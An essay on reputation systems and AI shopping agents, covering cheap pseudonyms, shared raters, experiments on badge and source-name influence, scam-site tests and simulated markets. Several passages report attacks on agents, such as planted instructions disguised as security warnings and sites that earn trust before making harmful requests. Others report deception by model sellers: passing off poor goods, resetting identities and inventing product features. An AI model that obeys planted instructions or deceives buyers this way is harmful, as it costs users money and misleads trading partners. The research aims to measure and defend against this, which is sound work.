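In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model how whitewashing affects everyone else. Players meet at random in pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Some players leave after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past conduct attached to a name, but a player can take a new name for free.

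When names are permanent, players can punish whoever cheated last time, and almost everyone cooperates. But if players can get new names for free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Newcomers, including honest ones, must therefore do badly enough that starting over isn't worthwhile. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. A newcomer cooperates while established players sometimes take advantage, and then counts as established.

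Friedman and Resnick also prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction *a* of the players leaves each round, the best average payoff is about 1 − *a*/(2 − *a*). When a tenth leave, this is about 0.95, compared with nearly 1 when names are permanent. If players instead agreed to trust newcomers until somebody cheated and then punish everyone, the punishment would never end in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

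The loss looks small on average, but newcomers bear it. For an honest pump shop that opened last month, dues might mean charging less or waiting for payment until the pump arrives. Friedman and Resnick give similar examples from early online markets, where new eBay sellers might have to accept lower prices and new traders of playing cards had to send their cards first. These dues work because a newcomer can meet them and then trade on normal terms. If agents refused every site without a record, an honest shop could never build one, and established shops would be safe from new competitors.

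An entry fee could replace dues, but it would keep out small honest sites. Suppose a fraudulent shop takes in $20,000 before its name gets a bad reputation, while a small honest shop expects to make $3,000 in its first year. Any fee high enough to deter the fraudulent shop would also deter the honest one. Friedman and Resnick similarly note that a fee that deters rich players from cheating may stop poor players from joining.

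"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends names that people cannot replace. A trusted intermediary would give each person one identifier for each kind of activity, using encryption so that it never learns which identifier belongs to whom. A person could still use an ordinary, replaceable name, but others would treat it with suspicion. The closest equivalent for websites is the legal identity on an Extended Validation certificate, but a fraudster can get a new one by setting up another company. Such an intermediary would also be one more body that could refuse an honest shop.

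Some plans for ranking AI agents already limit the influence of newcomers. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes that reports from new identities start with little influence and gain more over several reporting periods. An agent could speed this up by putting down a deposit or proving what software it runs. The ranking service would also audit about 1% to 5% of the reported relationships. New agents would still start with a rank above zero so that customers can find them. This helps honest newcomers, but a cheat who returns under a new identity would get the same starting rank.

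### Limiting the money at risk

Another approach is to accept that some scores will be false and limit the damage. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the harm each malicious user can do. That harm can still add up if one person poses as thousands of users. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits the total harm, in a design for markets where AI agents pay one another over a blockchain. Measurements of the ERC-8004 agent registry show that reputation in such markets is easy to fake.

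AgentValve gives each link of trust an amount of money, called its capacity. To pay a stranger $10, a buyer's agent must find a chain of links to the seller with $10 to spare on every link, or several chains that add up to $10. The program makes the payment and reserves that capacity, so no other payment can use it. If the buyer reports good service, the program frees the capacity and adds $10 to a direct link from buyer to seller. A neutral report only frees the capacity, and a bad report destroys it.

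The first links come from TrustRoots, seeds the protocol assumes to be honest. A new seller can get a starting capacity from a TrustRoot by paying a nonrefundable fee of the same amount, if the TrustRoot's budget allows it.

The chains provide this guarantee because money from honest buyers can reach a fraudster's group only across links that honest agents have extended to it. With two such links, each with a capacity of $10, at most $20 is at risk at any moment, whether the group has four identities or 10,000. Zhang and colleagues compared AgentValve with two ordinary rules, one that adds up positive reports and one that adds up the value of reported sales. Under those rules the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fake identities, while under AgentValve it stayed flat. The test confirms that the program does what the proof requires, but it isn't evidence of how real attackers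 would respond.

A payment over a single direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, roughly three times as much as a plain transfer. The bigger problem is that the system turns down many purchases. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from about six months of Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments, none larger than about $12. For 44% of them, the network didn't have enough trust between buyer and seller on any route. Even with the loosest limits on routes, only half of the payments went through, though nearly all did in artificial networks with more links. So AgentValve might work well in a mature market, but in a young one the agent would often have to give up on buying the pump.

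The limit also applies only to a single moment. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the program counts the report as neutral and frees the capacity, so the same seller can take the money again. Malicious buyers can also tie up capacity or destroy it with false complaints. Zhang and colleagues prove that the capacity these buyers destroy between honest agents is at most a fixed multiple of what they have paid honest sellers. The multiple is seven for chains of up to eight links.

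AgentValve also can't help an agent that is only deciding whether to believe a web page, because there is no payment to limit.

### When many agents share one rater

A rating that is honest and usually right can still do harm when many agents follow it. If 100 agents judge an honest shop independently, each with a 2% chance of wrongly avoiding it, an average of two will avoid it. If all 100 instead follow one rater with the same error rate, there is a 2% chance that they all avoid it.

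| | 100 separate judgements | One shared rater |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that avoid the shop | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none avoid it | 13% | 98% |
| Chance that ten or more avoid it | About 1 in 30,000 | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 avoid it | Practically zero | 2% |

The average loss is the same, but a shared rater concentrates it on a few shops. If agents judge separately, every honest shop loses about 2% of its agent customers, which most could survive, whereas if they share a rater, 20 in every 1,000 honest shops lose all of them. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a paper about employers that all rely on the same software, uses the term "outcome homogenization" for this kind of pattern, where the same individuals get bad results from many systems at once.

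A shared mistake is at least easier to notice and correct. An owner who loses all their agent customers overnight will notice, and one successful appeal brings them all back, whereas an owner who loses 2% to scattered mistakes may never find out.

Using a few raters would remove most of the danger of total exclusion. If four independent raters each served 25 agents, an honest shop would have about a 1 in 6 million chance of losing all 100, but a 7.8% chance of losing at least 25. Real raters are unlikely to be fully independent. If two of them buy the same list of suspicious domains, or use the same language model to read pages, they will share some mistakes.

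A shared rater can also make the agents' own choices worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate shared one. If both use the shared ranking, the firm that picks second gets the second name on the list, but if each uses its own independent ranking, the second firm often still gets its first choice. When the shared ranking is only somewhat more accurate, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would do better on average if neither used it.

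This result only partly applies to websites, because one agent's visit to a site rarely stops another from using it. It would apply if two agents wanted to buy the last drain pump. Kleinberg and Raghavan also mention that a shared algorithm can lock particular applicants out of a market, a concern that applies much better to a wrongly flagged site.

The loss in overall quality may also be modest. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms that each choose a ranking selfishly still get, in total, at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms, provided that each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A rater that makes only honest mistakes usually meets that condition. A bribed or hacked rater may not, since it could place a fraudulent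 shop above an honest one nearly every time. The loss has no upper limit if rankings can violate the condition by any amount.

### What an attacker gains from a popular rater

The more agents follow a rater, the more an attacker can earn by fooling it. Suppose it costs $200 to fool one rater, and each agent that then trusts the fraudulent shop brings in $5 before anyone notices. If every agent has its own rater, the attacker spends $200 to gain $5 and has no reason to attack. If the agents share a rater, the attack breaks even at 40 agents, and with a million agents it brings in $5 million. To make the attack unprofitable again, the shared rater would have to be far harder to fool or catch the fraud much sooner.

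A shared rater also lets a fraudster test a site before spending much money on it. If the rater wrongly passes 2% of fraudulent sites, a fraudster can set up 50 cheap ones, look up their ratings, and expect about one to pass. The fraudster can then buy stock photos and advertising for only that site, which every agent that uses the rater will trust.

As more agents rely on the same score, it also becomes more valuable to get a competitor flagged, or to buy the rater or one of its seeds. A paid certifier would at least have more future fees to lose as its following grew, but a rater that publishes an open score earns no fees from it.

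An agent could make attacks harder by buying only from shops that two independent raters approve, because a fraudster would then have to fool both. But if each rater wrongly flags 2% of honest shops, the agent would reject almost 4% of them.

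## Laboratory experiments on how agents respond to badges and source names

A fraudster gains from fooling a rater only if agents act on the rating. Researchers can measure how strongly a label influences agents by showing them the same choice many times and changing only that label. Most of these experiments test product badges or publisher names, not seals on whole websites, so they are only indirect evidence about the pump shop.

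### A badge given out at random

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop with listings copied from Amazon. Each page shows eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot of the page and is asked to buy a product that would suit a typical person.

For each of eight product types, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions and changed every price, star rating and review count by a random amount. They also put an "Overall Pick" badge on one randomly chosen product and "Sponsored" labels on one to four others. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made nearly 4,000 choices.

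In this experiment, good and bad staplers were equally likely to get the badge, so the badge carried no information about quality (its likelihood ratio was 1). If agents still chose badged products more often, the badge itself must have been the cause. In a real shop, products with a badge may also be cheaper or better, so a high rate of selection would not prove that the badge had any effect.

To separate the badge's effect from the others, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard choice model, the conditional logit. It gives each product a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is

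P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

A badge that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of selection by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, β was 1.06, so the badge multiplied the odds by 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection (odds of 1 to 9) would rise to 24.3% with the badge. It would rise to 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The "Sponsored" label instead lowered the 10% chance to 8.9%, 8.0% and 7.9% respectively. Sellers who disclose paid placement therefore make fewer sales to agents, which gives them a reason to prefer unlabeled promotion.

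Nobody told the models that the badge was random, and a marketplace's endorsement may well be good evidence elsewhere, so following it was not necessarily foolish. The experiment measures how much weight the models gave the badge, which is the advantage someone would gain by obtaining it dishonestly.

### What the badge is worth in money

The choice model includes price, so it also gives an estimate of how much more a seller could charge with the badge and still be chosen as often. The price can rise by a factor of exp(β / γ), where γ measures how strongly the agent avoids higher prices. For Claude Sonnet 4, this is exp(1.06 / 1.623), or 1.92, a 92% increase.

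| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| 0.1 more stars | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

On these figures, a pump that costs $40 without the badge could cost $77, $66 or $95 with it and sell equally well. Star ratings also appear from the table to be an attractive target for manipulation. With GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star was worth about as much as the badge, and the owner of the pump shop may have typed in its 4.8 stars.

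The larger price increases are extrapolations, though. The researchers multiplied each price by a random factor that was usually between 0.74 and 1.35, and fewer than 1 price in 200 rose by as much as 138%. The estimate assumes that agents would respond to such a jump as they did to smaller changes.

A more direct test found much smaller premiums. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one product, then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. In six of their conditions, the model chose that product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. The price increases that cancelled this advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

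The two experiments differ in several ways. The added sentences were the seller's own claims, while "Overall Pick" looked like the marketplace's judgement. A price difference is easier to notice between two nearly identical products than among eight different ones. Buecheler and colleagues also mostly tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But their result is a warning about experiments that report only how often agents choose the labelled product. When the products are otherwise equal, a label worth 2% of the price can seem to influence agents as much as one worth 20%.

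### Data feeds and instructions

Agents may soon buy from structured product lists more often than from pages designed for people. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a text-only list in JSON, a common data format. An agent that used a tool to look up a rating would probably receive it in a similar form.

The badge had an even larger effect in this format. The researchers also tried adding instructions to the request. In one version, they told the agent to ignore position and judge the products by their descriptions, prices, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags". In another, they added that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the chance that a product would be selected with the badge if it had a 10% chance without it, calculated from the published coefficients.

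| Format and request | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, general request | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Screenshot, ignore position | 18% | 17% | 33% |
| Screenshot, ignore position, price-sensitive user | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Data feed, general request | 58% | 56% | 73% |
| Data feed, ignore position | 33% | 27% | 40% |
| Data feed, ignore position, price-sensitive user | 14% | 11% | 22% |

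Telling the agent that the user cared about price removed most of the badge's effect. Telling it to ignore position was less effective. With screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 still favoured the top row almost as strongly as before. It seems easier to give an agent another criterion than to make it disregard something it has seen.

The price instruction is risky when some shops may be fraudulent. It would presumably make an agent pay less attention to honest seals too, and a fraudulent shop can offer a very low price because it never has to supply the goods.

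The size of these effects can change even when the shop stays the same. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row, and several products gained or lost a large share of the model's purchases. A test of how agents respond to a seal may therefore be out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

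### Credentials that sellers invent

The pump shop's "Verified Secure Merchant" badge is on the seller's own page, so the seller may have made it up. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested invented credentials in a market simulated by Microsoft, where assistant agents buy for customers and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants particular items and amenities, and the assistant has to find the cheapest business that offers all of them.

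Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. One restaurant claimed a place in the Michelin Guide, a James Beard Award nomination and an A+ from the health department. Another claimed more than 50,000 satisfied customers and a number-one ranking, and quoted a glowing review. Other businesses spread fear about their competitors or planted instructions telling the assistant to choose the business that planted them.

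The researchers counted payments to the manipulative business, with a maximum average of 3.0. The average was typically below 1.0 for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the false credentials and popularity claims, but its average reached 1.6 in the restaurant market when the planted instructions were disguised as an emergency security warning.

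GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. When given planted instructions, they often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Invented credentials and popularity claims also increased the payments it received, most clearly with the two small models. Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases for a useful comparison.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lot of weight to "Overall Pick" in one experiment and little to a Michelin listing in the other. The models may have treated the marketplace's endorsement differently from the seller's claims about itself. The difference could also come from the tasks. A badge can determine the choice when the request is for something a typical person would like, but a request for a certain dish, outdoor seating and the lowest price leaves few options. Because the experiments differed in both the source of the endorsement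 and the task, they can't show which mattered more.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026), which studies how models choose software tools from written descriptions, gives some support to the second explanation. Adding several kinds of praise to a tool's description raised how often it was chosen by 35 percentage points for one small model and 31 for another. The second model still never chose a tool that couldn't do the job. The first did so 31% of the time when the description contained praise, up from 5% without it. So a clear requirement can stop praise from leading an agent to an unsuitable tool, but only if the model checks the requirement reliably.

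A badge may still have a lot of influence when an agent has a clear requirement, such as finding a shop that sells a particular pump. A fraudulent shop can appear to meet that requirement. The requirement that matters is that the shop will deliver the pump, which the agent can't check from the page.

The assistants in Magentic Marketplace also accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. This could make any rating irrelevant, because an excellent record doesn't help a business if the assistant has already paid a faster competitor.

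### Famous names and impersonation

A well-known name can work like a badge, except that the model learned to associate it with quality during training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six providers. The researchers showed each model two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers from different journals and products from different shopping sites, and controlled for the order of the options.

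Many of the models consistently favoured certain names. These preferences partly made sense, since they changed with the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics but only 19% of the time for computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries.

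A name probably matters less in ordinary use than these percentages suggest. The alternatives were equivalent, as in the test with two matched products, so even a slight preference could decide the outcome every time.

A second experiment used real articles, which differ in more than their source. For each of 3,855 news events, the models chose among articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Khan and colleagues sometimes hid the outlets' names and sometimes swapped them between articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. The models still selected right-leaning articles when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

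When the researchers put a trusted outlet's name on another outlet's work, the models favored the work because of that name, so the swaps were in effect successful impersonations. A fraudulent pump shop could try the same thing by putting the dishwasher manufacturer's name at the top of its page. The models in the experiment had only the label to identify the source, whereas an agent with a browser can compare the site's domain with the company's official one.

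An agent that makes this comparison from memory may get it wrong. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the organisation's name, but 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck and 51% when it saw the address of its page on X. The address of the organisation's own website did not cause the same drop. The genuine X account therefore gets less trust than it has earned. Khan and colleagues also warn that attackers could design names that models associate with a trusted brand. The handle test doesn't measure how often such names would succeed.

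Telling the models not to favour any particular news source also hardly changed their preferences, and sometimes they chose left-leaning and centrist articles even more often. Positive instructions again worked better. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time when told to focus on price, up from 48%.

Supplying credentials instead of names had mixed results. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite them. But some models favoured news sources with more followers, while others favoured those with fewer. Models also responded differently to the year a source was established than to the equivalent age in years. A rater that publishes its evidence for agents to interpret can't assume they will all interpret it the same way.

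The twelve models, which included GPT-4.1-Mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, were all small. The larger ones had stronger preferences, which suggests that leading models might have them too. But leading models may also be better at following an instruction to ignore a source's name, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave.

Whenever the models had strong preferences, they ranked sources similarly, which makes shared mistakes more likely. An honest shop or small newspaper with an unfamiliar name could be ranked low by agents from several developers, even if those agents didn't share a rater.

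### When weaker sources repeat themselves

Agents often find sources that contradict one another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which source a model believes, using 13 models whose weights anyone can download. They took fictional people, buildings and companies from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and altered some of their details. They then gave each model two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't know the answer from training. The sources were fictional too, so no real newspaper's reputation could affect the result.

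The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each answer without a source, then added sources and measured the change. For example, if an answer's probability rose from 50% to 60% when it was attributed to a government agency and the other answer to a social media user, the agency had an advantage of 10 percentage points.

Across the 13 models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by named individuals and social media users. Eleven models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All of them tended to believe newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

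Repetition reversed this order. When two social media users gave the same answer in separate tables and a government agency gave a different one, every model favoured the users' answer. The average shift was 33.9 percentage points compared with the test without repetition. When the researchers listed both users above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models favoured the agency again. When they showed the same user's table twice, it was 30.0 points. This suggests that agreement between two users, which could be a reason to take their answer more seriously, wasn't the main cause of the shift.

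The models were therefore responding mainly to repeated text. One user posting the same thing twice had nearly the same effect as two users, so an attacker would need only one identity, not the many fake ones used in a Sybil attack. If the result carries over to web searches, a fraudulent shop could outweigh one consumer agency's warning by having its own claims copied onto a few other pages.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to judge the credibility of each source and disregard simple repetition, which reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order. Retraining one small model, Gemma-3-4B, worked better. Together with an instruction about credibility, it cut the shift caused by repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency and a social media user disagreed. Removing duplicates beforehand would also have worked here, as the researchers note, but it is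 harder on the real web, where copies differ in wording.

The models also had to answer without first reasoning in writing. A model that compares its sources step by step might detect that two of them are identical. But when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

### From a single choice to a scam website

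The mock shop ends when the agent chooses a product. Nothing is delivered, so the agent gets no evidence of whether the badge was misleading, and a dishonest seller has no reputation to lose. The agent also can't open a product page, search for complaints or ask the issuer whether the badge is genuine. All the listings came from real products on Amazon, so the worst outcome was choosing a poor product. Simulated markets that run for many rounds and include sellers who cheat remove some of these limits.

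Experiments that assign badges at random also can't show whether agents would learn to tell reliable badges from unreliable ones. To test this, researchers would have to make some badges more reliable than others and let agents see how their purchases turned out.

Mock shops also do not measure how much real users would lose. Li (2026) makes this point in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* about an experiment with the newer model gpt-6-sol, in which the experimenter invented the user's preferences and the value of each product. The experiment also found a form of influence that tests of badges would miss. When one model asked the user only about features that favoured a sponsored product, a second model recommended that product 70% of the time, compared with 40% after neutral questions. The second model was never shown a label or told who the sponsor was. The effect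 occurred only when the first model was explicitly instructed to leave out the competitor's main strength. A milder commercial instruction had no effect.

The test closest to the pump shop uses copies of real scam websites. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake ALDI shop reached through Google's top sponsored listing. The shop used the supermarket chain's name on an unrelated .shop domain and displayed a "Trusted Store" label with four certifications that named no issuer. It offered an $86.53 television on wheels that the real ALDI in Australia doesn't sell.

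The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites so that agents could use them safely, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Many of the scam sites had borrowed seals, invented reviews or false endorsements. Every scam site also had at least one visible warning sign, such as a rental deposit that would not count towards the rent. An agent counted as deceived if it completed the harmful step, for example by paying or entering a password.

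Six models released in 2026 were deceived on 11% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of the scam tasks. The rate was 18% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 23% for Kimi K3. Some agents noticed suspicious terms but accepted them anyway, sometimes treating the user's original request as permission.

The same models did much better when the researchers asked them whether a site was legitimate or a scam, recognising 88% to 100% of the scams. Many of the failures therefore came from not considering the question, and an agent could avoid some of them without any outside rating by asking itself whether the site is a scam before every payment.

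False alarms would limit how useful that check is. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% of the scams but also called about three of the 53 legitimate sites (6%) scams. At those rates, if 50 of every 1,000 shops were fraudulent, it would flag 49 fraudulent shops and 57 honest ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had no false alarms, although 53 sites are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. With a one-sentence warning added to the ordinary tasks, agents fell for fewer scams but also completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites.

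The deception rates don't measure the effect of the seals, because the researchers added seals to make the sites realistic and the sites differ in many other ways. No experiment seems to have randomly assigned real trust seals to websites or given agents a reputation score for each domain. Nobody appears to have rerun the "Overall Pick" experiment on models from late 2026, either. Wu and colleagues' rebuilt sites would suit a test of seals. Researchers could show agents each scam and each legitimate site with and without a seal, and let some of the agents check the seal in the certifier's register.

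## Simulated markets in which agents rate sellers

A shop can earn a good record honestly and then use it to cheat. A simulated market can show this, unlike a mock shop, because it runs for many rounds. Sellers deliver good or bad products, buyers find out which, and what they learn can affect the next round. Some simulations also let a seller return under a new name after committing one large fraud.

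In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model when cheating is profitable. They treat a good record as a kind of capital, because it brings in orders. More orders mean more future profit to lose by cheating, but also more of other people's money to steal now.

Suppose the pump shop has a good record, takes $10,000 in orders a month and keeps $1,000 of that as profit. If it ships nothing for a month and keeps all the money, it gains an extra $9,000 but then needs a new name. The shop still comes out ahead if rebuilding its record takes six months without profit, because it loses only $6,000, but if rebuilding takes a year, it loses $12,000 and would have done better by staying honest.

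Gatta and colleagues' model also includes a fixed cost of starting again and a deposit that grows with the seller's orders. A fixed cost of $4,000 would deter this shop in the six-month case, but not a shop ten times its size, which would come out $30,000 ahead before paying it. A deposit worth half a month's orders, which a cheat would forfeit, would deter both, but honest shops would have to tie up money too.

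A site can also build trust with an agent without any rater. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would carry out a harmful request from a website that had first given them genuine help. Codex with GPT-5.5 complied in 25.0% of scenarios without earlier help and in 85.7% with the most help. For ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash, the share rose from 37.5% to 67.9%. No attack succeeded when the agents had to check that each sensitive action was necessary and authorised, however much the site had helped.

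### Buyers that make little use of a seller's record

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market like the one in Akerlof's paper. Language models played twelve sellers and twelve buyers for 50 steps. One deceiver controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. It sold only poor cars, worth $5,000 each to a buyer, and advertised them as better. The typical price for a car in mint condition was $42,500 to $50,000. At each step, a buyer saw up to five listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's score, and could buy at most one car.

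A seller's score was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When one of the deceiver's names fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new name that started at 0.8. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the deceiver's fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A buyer that refused every seller below 0.7 would have avoided many of the deceiver's listings, though not those under new names. Karten and colleagues found that buyers didn't use this difference in scores systematically.

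The buyers still avoided most of the fraud. When the deceiver controlled three of the twelve sellers (25%), it took less than 5% of the market's revenue. When it controlled nine (75%), it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model did the buying. But buyers also bought less as fraud became more common, with bids falling from about ten per step to six. Buyers in these markets could see the scores, so the results don't separate the effect of the scores from that of the prices and descriptions.

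Karten and colleagues then gave buyers extra instructions, called the "Skeptical Guardian". These listed the usual price range for each level of quality, warned that some sellers lie, and told buyers to weigh the description, the score and their own past purchases. With six dishonest sellers and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyers, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by about 30%, while the number of purchases stayed similar. Buyers went from heavy losses to almost breaking even. The instructions combined several kinds of advice, so the improvement may have come from buyers paying more attention to scores or just from their getting better at spotting suspicious prices.

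The experiment ran each setting only three times, so it can't reliably rank the buyer models. The starting score of 0.8 also made new names unusually valuable to the deceiver. A lower starting score would have helped buyers but hurt honest newcomers, as the theory of cheap pseudonyms predicts.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found a similar weakness in GPT-5.1. Their sellers are like repair shops. Each buyer has a small or a big problem, but only the seller knows which, and a dishonest seller can do the cheap repair and charge for the expensive one. In each market, four sellers and four buyers interacted for 16 rounds. In half of the markets, buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds.

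Buyers chose mainly by price and often went back to sellers even while losing money. When sellers were instructed to maximise their own profit, buyers earned a total of $55 per market if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by never buying anything. When sellers had no stated goal, buyers earned more with recognition ($184) than without it ($103).

In an earlier experiment in which people played this game, sellers left 73% of big problems unsolved when buyers couldn't recognise individual sellers and 64% when they could. For GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal, the figures were nearly 100% and 87%. Each buyer saw only its own history, so the game tests whether agents avoid a seller that cheated them, not whether they would use a public score.

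### How sellers plan around a score

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers' behavior. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller therefore made $4 by selling a good product honestly but $6 by passing off a poor one as good, which lost the buyer $4.

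In each round, the researchers asked every seller about five known weaknesses of reputation systems and offered it a choice between two plans. The answers did not enter the sellers' memory, so they couldn't affect later trades.

| Weakness | Plan that exploits it | How often sellers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| The market is about to close | Sell poor products, since there are no future sales to lose | 100% |
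| A seller can reset its identity | Drop a name with bad reviews and start again | 63% |
| New sellers have no history | Sell poor products before buyers can see any ratings | 43% |
| Sellers can build a score on cheap sales | Cut prices to gain a high score quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear late | Cheat before the bad ratings show up | 16% |

These percentages are weak evidence of which tricks sellers would think of on their own, because the questions described each trick and offered it as an option. The question about resetting an identity described every seller as having many bad reviews from past fraud, whether or not this was true. An honest new shop might also cut prices to gain a reputation.

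The sellers' actions are better evidence. They reset their identities about 11 times per run, roughly once per seller. Their instructions listed this option, so the result shows that GPT-4o will erase its record when given an easy way to do so.

### Warrants that put money behind a claim

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a listing. A seller that advertised a good product with a warrant put $8 at stake. A buyer that received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8. The seller would then lose $2, having received $8 for the product, spent $2 making it and forfeited $8.

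If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a seller that cheats under a warrant expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars. This is less than the $4 from an honest sale if p is above 1/4, so a warrant can discourage cheating even if most cheated buyers never challenge the claim.

Deceptive sales fell from an average of 45.8 per run without warrants to 14.0 with them, or from 13% of all sales to 3%. Buyers' total gains nearly doubled and sellers' profits rose by about a third.

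However, Lei and colleagues compared warrants with scores that had no effect on sales, because buyers had more than enough money to buy everything on sale and did so. The experiment therefore shows that warrants work better than almost no penalty, but not that they work better than scores that buyers act on.

Warrants were also voluntary, so a seller could have listed poor products as good without a warrant and still sold them all. A seller interested only in profit would have done so every time. GPT-4o cheated less anyway, which suggests it was responding to how the instructions described the market as well as to the money at stake.

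Further tests also suggest that wording matters. The researchers let sellers exchange messages and posted a notice about higher fees, a price war or an urgent debt. Without warrants, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 per run to between 7 and 10, a bigger drop than warrants had produced. Adding warrants cut the number to zero after the fee notice and to one after the debt notice. After the price-war notice, there were 8.0 deceptive sales with warrants and 9.8 without, a negligible difference given how much the five runs varied.

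Other experiments give some support to the general idea. Lei and colleagues cite one in which human buyers dealt with model sellers, and warrants also reduced cheating. In a single-round version of Erlei and Meub's repair market, requiring sellers to solve the customer's problem brought every buyer into the market, though many sellers still overcharged.

A warrant could be especially useful to an honest pump shop that opened last month, because an agent could rely on the stake without knowing the shop's history. The shop might stake the pump's price on delivery within ten days. In the simulation, though, the program always had access to the true quality and resolved every challenge correctly. A real market would need someone to decide whether the pump had arrived, and some buyers would falsely say that it hadn't. Whoever held the stakes and settled these disputes could treat some shops unfairly,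 much as a certifier could. Small shops might also lack the cash to back every open order.

### Penalties based on complaints

Many claims are hard to check even after a purchase. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty that a platform can apply using only complaints. In the paper's simulated market, language models acted as merchants, writing listings for products from real catalogues. The researchers had each product's full description, so they could measure what share of the features a merchant added were false. In a preliminary test, 63% to 80% were false even when merchants under pressure to compete were instructed to be honest.

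After each round, the platform lowers a merchant's score by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the merchant's complaint rate, r is its current score from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The platform does not penalize complaints up to the rate τ, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. It does not know which merchants are honest, so it sets τ by adding a margin to the complaint rate of the merchants with the fewest complaints, assuming that they are mostly honest. In the experiment, τ was about 7.5%.

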